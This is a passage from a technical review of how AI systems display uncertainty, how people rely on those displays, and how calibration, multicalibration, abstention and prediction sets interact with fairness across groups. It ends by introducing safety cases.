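| Rejects 20 answers, mostly wrong ones | 80% | 75 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 90% |

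Appropriate reliance means following the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A warning that lowers users' agreement with the system from 100% to 80% could raise their accuracy by ten points or lower it by twelve, so a study that reports only agreement can't show whether the warning helped.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim and colleagues measured all four outcomes. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes/no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, selected so that half were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

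| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Accuracy overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not significant. The groups rated the system about equally trustworthy, but people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges).

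People without AI did best, but that result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better system, unhedged answers would start to help once about 75% of them were right. At that point, adding hedges at random would lower people's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, while one on a wrong answer raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 89% of questions right if its answers were unhedged and 80% if they were hedged. Hedging incorrect answers rather than correct ones matters more as a system becomes more accurate.

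The choice of phrase can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% that began "I'm sure it's". But people in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with 73% of answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers went on to give an explanation and links, which may have reassured people.

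### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* used a similar task to test where in an answer to show uncertainty. Its 192 American participants, nearly all graduates and none in medical jobs, answered eight yes/no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was wrong on half of them. Of the four groups of 48, one saw no uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step (relation level), and one saw doubtful words shaded red (token level).

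The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without any uncertainty display (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, so accuracy didn't change. Perhaps people treated the unmarked parts as safe, as one of the U-Lens users did.

The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Their confidence in their own answers was also 0.4 standard deviations lower. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. But the diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, and these may have satisfied people more than the uncertainty scores did.

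The single score slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers (by 0.23 standard deviations) but did not significantly change agreement or checking. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, so the experiment shows how people respond to typical displays, not to accurate ones.

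### Recalibrated forecasts of rain and loans

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrated predictions change people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Participants learned the outcome after each case and then rated their trust in the system.

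Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for the rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for the loan predictions. Showing people the recalibrated numbers hardly changed the correlation between their decisions and the predictions, and their stated trust did not change significantly either.

This does not show that calibration is useless. Recalibration improved the Brier score only from 0.153 to 0.142 for rain and from 0.142 to 0.137 for loans, so people had little improvement to notice in 20 cases. Their five-point answer scale was also too coarse to register many changes of a few percentage points. Correlation is also a poor test of calibration. If a system adds ten points to every probability of rain and people follow its numbers exactly, the correlation is still perfect, even though they cancel too many picnics.

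### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues also tried changing the numbers to suit the people reading them. They used prospect theory, a model of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A stated probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

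With γ = 0.71, a value earlier researchers fitted to Americans' choices, people feel a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 5% as about 11%. The correction inverts the formula, so if the true probability is 79%, the system shows 90%, which should feel like 79%.

In both experiments, people's decisions correlated significantly more strongly with the corrected and recalibrated numbers than with numbers that were only recalibrated. Stated trust again did not change. The researchers take the higher correlation as a sign of greater trust that did not show up in people's ratings.

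A simpler explanation is that the correction moves probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and this wider spread raises their correlation with people's decisions even if people treat the numbers exactly as before. Suppose the displayed probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and people's decisions follow them apart from unrelated variation of the same size. The correlation is 20/√(20² + 20²) ≈ 0.71. If the correction stretches the probabilities to a standard deviation of 30 points and the unrelated variation stays the same, the correlation rises to about 0.83.

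Nizri and colleagues included a control group that saw similar corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes, and its correlation was significantly lower. But people in that group could see that the forecasts were worthless and stop following them. A better control would stretch the probabilities by an arbitrary formula and keep the real outcomes.

Users can also follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. The loan experiment could have tested this directly, because participants earned up to ten cents for each good decision and lost up to ten cents for each bad one. Nizri and colleagues compared the methods on trust and correlation, but not on these earnings.

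The corrected number is no longer the true probability, which matters most at the extremes. A 10% chance of melanoma appears as about 4.5%. If a user asks what the number means, the honest answer is "of 100 people with this result, about 10 have melanoma", which reveals that the display is wrong. At the other end, the exact correction turns 90% into about 97%. The paper uses an approximation with an average error of about one point, but the approximation as printed turns 90% into 99.8% and 95% into more than 100%. A patient would reasonably read 99.8% as near certainty, even though one in ten such answers is wrong.

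The formula also describes average behaviour in choices between gambles. The correction would mislead a patient who takes a stated 90% at face value, and it would distort the output of an app that uses the displayed number in a cost rule.

### The case for overstated confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) adjust the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. Participants identified the periods of paintings, identified cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in Reddit comments or guessed people's incomes. They answered, saw advice from an "AI" and could then revise their answer. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

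People changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose a formula for the displayed confidence:

shown confidence = σ(α|a| + β)

Here a is the logit of the original confidence and σ is the sigmoid function. α and β determine how much the display exaggerates the confidence. For example, α = 1 and β = 1 would turn 60% into 80% and 88% into 95%.

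In the main experiment, with 50 Americans per task, the inflated confidence raised final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the data from both countries were combined (p = 0.009).

Overstating confidence helps when people underuse advice that is better than their own judgement. If a person is right a share h of the time, the advice is right a share a of the time, and the person follows it in a share f of cases regardless of its confidence, the final accuracy is

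(1 − f)h + fa

In the painting task, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time. People who followed the advice in half of all cases would be right 77% of the time, and those who followed it in 70% of cases would be right 82% of the time.

People can underuse good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting every AI answer.

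But one level of exaggerated confidence doesn't suit everyone. An art historian who is right 95% of the time would do worse by following the same advice more often, with accuracy falling from 92.5% to 91.5%. The benefit also depends on the quality of the advice. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the gain was 3.1 percentage points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 when it was right 75% of the time. A company would have to reduce the exaggeration whenever its system became less accurate, which is when it is least likely to know the right level.

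Overstating confidence is also dangerous when errors are seriously harmful, because it can raise the displayed probability above the threshold for acting on an answer. Under the earlier assumptions, a patient who sees "95%" on a dose with an 88% chance of being right would take it when they should call a pharmacist.

It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the displayed confidence was too high. Regular users might notice and start to discount it, and the company would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users in their experiments, and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

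The dispute is over whether a confidence figure should state a fact or nudge the user. In health and driving it should stay factual, because people use it to decide how much risk to take. If a company finds that its users reject too much good advice, it can word the recommendation more firmly and keep the number accurate. For example, an app could say "We recommend seeing a doctor this week. About 80 in 100 people with this result need treatment."

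### Explaining a system's limits

Another approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five introductions with 418 people in the UK. The introductions described an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions. The shortest had no examples, while the fullest warned that slight blurring, rotation or changes in brightness could greatly alter the result. Everyone then saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the training images, and a map of the areas that influenced the result.

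Participants rated their trust in each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, but made no decisions. The choice of introduction explained only about 5% of the variation in these ratings. The warning about limits was the only introduction that reliably changed how closely the ratings matched the system's actual performance, and only on some measures of performance. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people hardly distinguished between them.

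Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues argue that people nevertheless picked up on the quality of the predictions, since the set of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance. But much of that could come from differences in accuracy between the sets. Two people who both rate their trust at 70 have gaps of 0 and 20 if their sets were 70% and 90% accurate. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

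Experts can also follow wrong predictions when they are shown uncertainty scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts saw a model's labels for blood cells along with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. The model had given low uncertainty to half of the wrong labels, so those scores were misleading. The study had only five participants and no comparison group without scores, so it does not show whether the scores helped.

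### When the user has no better answer

Showing the AI's confidence had the clearest benefit in a task that people could do fairly well alone. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to judge whether 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Participants got feedback after every decision. The AI was right 80% of the time.

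| Help shown | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw the AI's confidence outperformed people without help by about half a standard deviation and did slightly better than the AI alone. The researchers did not test the 3.5-point gap between showing confidence and showing only the prediction for statistical significance. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but reliance did. Seeing the confidence, rather than only the prediction, made people follow the AI's errors less often when confidence was low but more often when it was high.

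The studies can be compared by what they measured.

| Study | Stated trust | Agreement with the system | Following right and wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Trust ratings unchanged; willingness to use fell with first-person hedges | Fell with first-person hedges | Followed fewer wrong answers | Rose with first-person hedges |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Unchanged | Rose with shaded words | Followed more of both with shaded words | Unchanged |
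| Nizri and colleagues | Unchanged | Correlation rose with the correction | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Not measured | People revised answers more often | Not compared | Rose with overstated confidence |
| Ventura and colleagues | Small changes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Behzad and colleagues | Unchanged | Rose with confidence shown | Followed fewer doubtful errors and more confident ones | Rose compared with no help |

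A warning can improve a decision only if the user has something better to do than accept the answer. Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure of its advice about a missed tablet, and a patient choosing among four options would guess right 25% of the time. If an error carries a loss of 100, the expected loss is 40 from accepting the advice and 75 from guessing. The patient should take the doubtful advice, as they would have without the warning. The warning becomes useful only if there is a third option, such as calling a pharmacist, with a loss of 5.

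Kim and colleagues' results show that a warning alone can do little. When a wrong answer came with a first-person hedge, people got the question right 52% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Even if a system hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people might still get nearly half of the hedged questions wrong, unless they learned to take the hedges more seriously.

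The same difficulty affects choices with more options. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, one participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

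### Next steps that a system can offer

Kim and colleagues' participants seem to have done better by looking up answers themselves than by reconsidering hedged ones. People without AI reported searching the internet for 93% of questions and got 74% right overall, including 65% of those the AI got wrong. People shown a first-person hedge reported searching for only 34% of questions. A chatbot can make looking up an answer easier, for example by opening the official drug leaflet at the passage on missed doses.

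A cited passage has to answer the user's question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they offer weak support. For example, a wrong answer about a drug would look checked if it linked to a leaflet for a different form of that drug. Specific evidence helps more than a general explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%, while confidence was not a strong predictor of switching.

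Sometimes the user has the missing information. Wang and colleagues describe a lung cancer model that was highly uncertain about a 71-year-old man, mainly because its records showed only that he smoked. An oncologist commented that they needed to know how much he smoked. A system for patients could ask them this and recalculate the risk. A chatbot that is unsure about a missed tablet can ask for the drug's exact name and when the dose was due.

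A system could also ask users for their own judgement before showing its answer. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overreliance, but it suits tasks such as estimating incomes better than choosing a dose, because a patient with no idea of the right dose could only guess.

When neither the system nor the user can resolve the doubt, the best step is usually to contact someone who can. A patient who is told only "This answer may be wrong" has to work out whom to call and how urgently. A more useful message gives a pharmacist's number, a deadline for calling, and pharmacist-approved instructions for what to do until then.

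The developer should then measure how many people take the step. Suppose 100 patients see a warning on chatbot answers that are right 60% of the time, and a pharmacist would always give the right advice. If 30 patients call the pharmacist and the other 70 follow the chatbot, about 28 get wrong advice. If a button that dials the pharmacist raises the number of callers to 80, about 8 get wrong advice.

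## Uncertainty and fairness across groups

A system can help its users on average while failing one group of them. Suppose a skin app's prediction sets are meant to contain the true condition for 90% of users. They contain it for 92% of a group that makes up nine tenths of users, and for 72% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, as intended. Yet people in the smaller group get a list without their condition 28% of the time, three and a half times as often as the others.

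Overconfidence in some of a chatbot's answers can also cancel out underconfidence in others. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers about computer security from the small model Qwen3-8B. Among answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks like good calibration. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers, at almost the same average confidence.

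### Gaps in the data and errors in the labels

Uncertainty estimates reveal some causes of unfairness but miss others. Under-representation of a group can show up as epistemic uncertainty, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for this uncertainty on a validation set with the same mix of people as the future users. If the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly about some cases, the developer can check which groups those cases come from and collect more examples. This check fails when all the networks make the same mistake about a group, or when the validation set contains too few of its members.

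Poor measurement adds aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose people with older phones send a skin app blurrier photographs. A model that assumes equal noise in every photograph will be too confident about these users and not confident enough about the rest. A model that estimates the noise in each photograph can avoid this error.

Biased labels are harder to detect. Bhatt and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and severely underpredicted illness among Black patients. An uncertainty estimate does not reveal this kind of bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same symptoms, and 300 people in each have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 270 of them in the first group and 150 in the second. A model trained on these diagnoses predicts a 27% probability of disease for people in the first group and 15% for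 people in the second. A calibration check against the same records finds no error in either group. The 95% range for the second group is about 13% to 17%, far below the true 30%, and more records of the same kind would narrow the range without moving it closer to 30%.

Recalibration, ensembles and conformal prediction all treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they cannot expose this error. The developer needs an independent measurement, such as a disease test given to a random sample of each group, including people whom no doctor has diagnosed.

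### Multicalibration

A system is calibrated within a group if it passes the usual calibration test on its outputs for that group alone. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, argue that this standard is too weak. They imagine a lender that predicts the same low probability of repayment for every member of a disadvantaged community. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but they harm the members who would have repaid.

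Their stronger standard, multicalibration, requires calibration in every group on a chosen list at once, to within a tolerance α. The groups can overlap, and a group can be anyone whom a simple rule picks out from the data, such as women over 60 with a previous diagnosis. The algorithm for achieving it works as follows:

1. Start with a probability for every case, either 50% for all of them or the output of an existing model.
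2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. For each group and each interval, collect the group's cases whose current probability lies in that interval, and skip collections that are too small to measure.
3. Compare the average probability in each collection with the share of positive outcomes. If the gap is larger than the tolerance allows, shift every probability in the collection by the gap.
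4. Repeat the search, since a correction for one group can upset another. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.
5. Replace the probabilities in each interval with their average.

Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers with 70% confidence, and 140 are right, so its confidence is accurate overall. The developer lists three groups: everyone, people over 60, and women. The algorithm first corrects the confidence of answers to people over 60, then of answers to women, and then goes through the groups again.

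| Users | Answers right | At first | After over-60s | After women | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 20 of 50 (40%) | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Older men | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Younger women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Younger men | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Ordinary recalibration would leave all 200 answers at 70%, because 70% is correct on average. Separate corrections for women and for people over 60 would each give 60%, which is still too high for older women. The algorithm produced the right figure here even though "older women" was not on the list of groups. But the guarantee covers only listed groups, so a developer should add every combination that matters.

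Each correction reduces the total squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. Because the corrections reduce this distance, multicalibration should in theory sacrifice almost no accuracy.

The proof requires a large number of labelled cases. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also proportional to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45, and halving the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Part of the difficulty is that each correction depends on earlier ones, so checking the same cases repeatedly can lead to overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the overfitting with methods from differential privacy, which give the algorithm only noisy answers about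 the data.

### Tests against ordinary recalibration

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. On tabular data, the algorithms did not significantly improve the calibration of simple neural networks in the worst-calibrated group. On images and text, the 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases. The table shows this error for three neural networks.

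| Task | No correction | Isotonic regression | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting medical visits from a table | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Classifying product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Isotonic regression, which ignores groups, did better than the multicalibration algorithm on toxic comments. On medical visits, the algorithm lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. In theory, accuracy should barely fall, but the theory does not account for the cases that the developer must hold out of training to make the correction. Multicalibration algorithms also needed a wide search for good settings, which isotonic regression did not need.

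A newer method from Meta, *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), gets better results on tabular data. It fits decision trees that correct a model's probabilities, using the current probability as one of the inputs, and repeats this until the results on held-out cases stop improving. The developer names features that matter, such as age and country, but doesn't have to define groups.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tables, starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large collection of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2017 algorithm. On short lists of named groups, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively. The gains depended heavily on the amount of data. The reduction was 93% on a table with 3.2 million rows but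 2.8% on one with 11,079.

Some of this improvement may come from adding a stronger model to a weak one, since decision trees can learn patterns that logistic regression misses. In a fairer comparison with 27 live models at Meta that already used decision trees and Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. But that comparison measured overall performance, so it doesn't show how much any particular group of people gained.

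Groups can also be based on the answer instead of the user. Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by the topic of the question and by features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it revised an earlier claim. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with grouping by topic alone. A company can use this method only if it can see the reasoning and has another language model to label it.

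A developer should therefore begin with ordinary recalibration and measure the error in each group. Multicalibration is worth trying if a gap remains and there are many thousands of labelled cases. With a few hundred, it is more likely to fit noise.

### Calibrated probabilities or equal error rates

Many people would call a system fair if it makes mistakes equally often in every group. Equal error rates generally conflict with calibration when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the outcome. Suppose a test warns of a disease that affects 50 of 100 people in Group A and 20 of 100 in Group B. In each group, it detects 80% of those with the disease, and 80% of its warnings are right.

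| Group | With the disease | Correct warnings | False warnings | Healthy people warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A healthy person in Group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in Group B. The developer could raise Group B's false-alarm rate to 20% to match Group A's. Group B would then get 16 false alarms and 16 correct warnings, so a warning would be right 50% of the time in Group B, compared with 80% in Group A.

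Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of warnings that are right, and m is the share of true cases that the test misses. If two groups have the same v and m but different b, their false-alarm rates must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. Suppose people with the disease get the same average probability x in both groups, and healthy people get the same average y. Calibration within a group means that the average probability equals the base rate, so b = bx + (1 − b)y, which rearranges to

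y = b(1 − x)/(1 − b)

If the two groups have different base rates b, both equations can hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The dispute began with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. The scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. But the news organisation ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk.

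A developer has to let the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or the meaning of a warning differ between groups. Chouldechova suggests that letting the meaning differ may be best in some cases. In Broward County, equalising false-alarm rates while keeping the meaning of a warning the same would have led the system to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example about rain. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so both forecasts match how often it rained. On dry days, the first city had a forecast of 80% and the second had 20%, but this difference is not evidence of unfair treatment because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023)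 adds that a risk score can be calibrated within groups and have the same AUC in each, so calibration is compatible with some forms of equality.

These arguments are convincing for a probability that a user reads. A patient who sees "10%" needs it to mean ten in a hundred people like them. The arguments are less convincing when an institution uses the score to impose a penalty, because the people it wrongly labels are harmed. Recorded outcomes may also be biased. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the recorded base rates may partly reflect whom the police catch.

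A service can keep the displayed probability calibrated and make any fairness adjustment in the decision that follows. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that starting from calibrated scores often, but not always, made the adjusted decisions fairer or more accurate. Using a person's group to set their decision threshold may be illegal in some settings, so a developer needs legal advice first.

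### When abstention widens the gap

Withholding uncertain answers can raise average accuracy while harming a group. Suppose a system answers 900 people in a large group and 100 in a small one, then starts withholding answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

| Group | Right before | Answer rate with threshold | Right among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (900) | 90% | 80% | 97.5% |
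| Small (100) | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 87% | 78% | 93.8% |

The overall figures clearly improve. But the small group gets fewer answers, and those answers are less accurate than before, because the threshold removed 30 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found, in tests on five image and text datasets, that letting a model abstain when its confidence was below a threshold widened accuracy gaps between groups and sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. The problem is worst when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, if most cancers in the training photographs had a doctor's ruler beside them, an app might label a cancer photographed without a ruler as harmless, with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

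Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked well for models that were equally accurate in every group before any abstention. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), their training method was group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. This method usually requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Jones and colleagues left open how to weigh the drawbacks of abstention and whether it is fair for a model to answer more often for some groups than for others.

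If a system is calibrated within each group, a threshold of 95% keeps the error rate among delivered answers at or below 5% in every group. Groups can still differ in how often they get an answer and in how burdensome a handover is. Suppose calling a pharmacist is a burden of 5 units for most patients but 20 for someone who doesn't speak the pharmacist's language. If the harm from an error is 100 units, the cost rule lowers that person's threshold from 95% to 80%, which gives them riskier answers. Providing an interpreter is a better remedy than lowering the threshold.

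### Prediction sets that help some people more

In later experiments with human participants, Cresswell and colleagues found that prediction sets improved some groups' decisions more than others'. The gap grew when they set a separate threshold for each group to equalize coverage, which is the obvious way to make the sets fair. They proposed making the sets similar in size across groups instead, which reduced the gap.

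List length can explain this result. A group for which the model is less accurate needs longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are harder to use. Suppose a group has 72% coverage with two conditions on each list, and needs five to reach 90%. With the longer list, someone guessing at random from it would be right 18% of the time instead of 36%, but an expert who always recognises the right condition when it is listed would be right 90% of the time instead of 72%.

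Making the lists equal in length lowers coverage for the harder cases, so more of their lists omit the true condition. Whether equal length or equal coverage is better depends on how the service uses the list. If an app refers everyone whose list includes melanoma, coverage matters more, because the patient never needs to read the list. If people choose from the list themselves, the developer should compare how often each group chooses correctly. More training data for the poorly recognised group would improve both coverage and length.

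### Unequal understanding

A fair estimate can still lead to unequal harm if some people can't understand it. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in the United States and Germany in which 20% of participants could not identify the largest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%, and almost 30% could not identify it among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Sivaprasad and Reiter cite studies showing that understanding of health risks varies with age and that understanding of graphs varies with education.

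In the earlier example, a warning appears on chatbot answers that are right 60% of the time. If 90 of 100 people in one group understand the warning and call a pharmacist, about 4 of the remaining 10 get wrong advice. If only 60 of 100 call in another group, about 16 of the remaining 40 get wrong advice, even though the 60% estimate is equally accurate for both groups.

According to Bhatt and colleagues, categories such as "high" and "low" are easier to understand and may help people who struggle with numbers. Because readers often misjudge the cutoffs, a category works best with an instruction, such as "Low confidence: call a pharmacist before you take this."

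A user's language can affect both how well calibrated a model's confidence is and how the user interprets it. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. Reading confidence from internal layers chosen for each language improved calibration, but a company that receives only the model's text output can't do this. The company also has to test translated warnings, since a phrase that English speakers take to mean 85% may suggest a different probability in another language.

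A display that works well for others can be unusable for someone with a disability. A blind patient can't use red shading or an icon array unless a screen reader can give the same information in words. A deaf patient can't use a button that dials a pharmacist, so the service needs a text alternative.

The experiments on displays provide little evidence about these groups, because several relied on young people or graduates. A design that worked for those participants may fail for a 75-year-old who takes several medicines and is more likely to need the warning.

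### Checks from the label to the user's response

An unfair result can arise at any stage, so a developer has to compare groups at each one.

| Stage | What to compare between groups | What can supply it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | How often records match an independent test | Retesting random samples from each group | Some outcomes have no better test |
| Estimate | Calibration error, Brier score and AUC | Recalibration, then multicalibration if a gap remains | Small groups have too few cases |
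| Prediction set | Coverage and length | Separate thresholds, and more data for hard cases | Equal coverage and equal length can conflict |
| Abstention | Answer rate, and errors among delivered answers | A risk–coverage curve for each group, and training for equal accuracy | How much answer rates may differ |
| Display | How many people can explain what the message means | Comprehension tests in each language and accessible format | Estimation methods can't supply this |
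| Response | How many people get help, and how many end up with a right answer | Trials before release and follow-up after it | People who stop using the service are hard to trace |

The checks require knowing who belongs to which group, and many services don't record ethnicity or disability. Bhatt and colleagues report that a developer who can only predict people's groups from other data generally can't determine the true size of a disparity. A service can instead ask people to volunteer their ethnicity or disability status for a test, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

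The checks also take more data than an overall test. To distinguish 85% coverage from a promised 90%, a developer needs about 200 labelled cases from the group, which gives a sampling error of about 2.5 points. If the group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample would have to include about 2,000 people, so recruiting members of the group directly is cheaper. When a group is too small to recruit enough members this way, the developer should record it as untested, and the app should refer its members to a person instead of showing them a figure based on everyone else.

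## What a safety case must show

After checking calibration, testing the warnings and comparing groups, a developer still has to make a safety case, which is an argument that the results together show the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that carmakers and health services now use it too.

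Test results alone are rarely enough. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50% (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). At that rate, showing that an airliner has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. Engineers instead combine tests with reasons to believe that the design contains few serious faults, and a safety case sets out both.

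### Claims, arguments, evidence and counter-arguments

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a system. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In the "96% confident" display discussed earlier, the claim is that the figure is accurate for questions about missed tablets, and the evidence is that pharmacists found 192 of 200 answers correct. The argument is that the 200 questions were a random sample of those that patients ask, so the result should hold for future questions.

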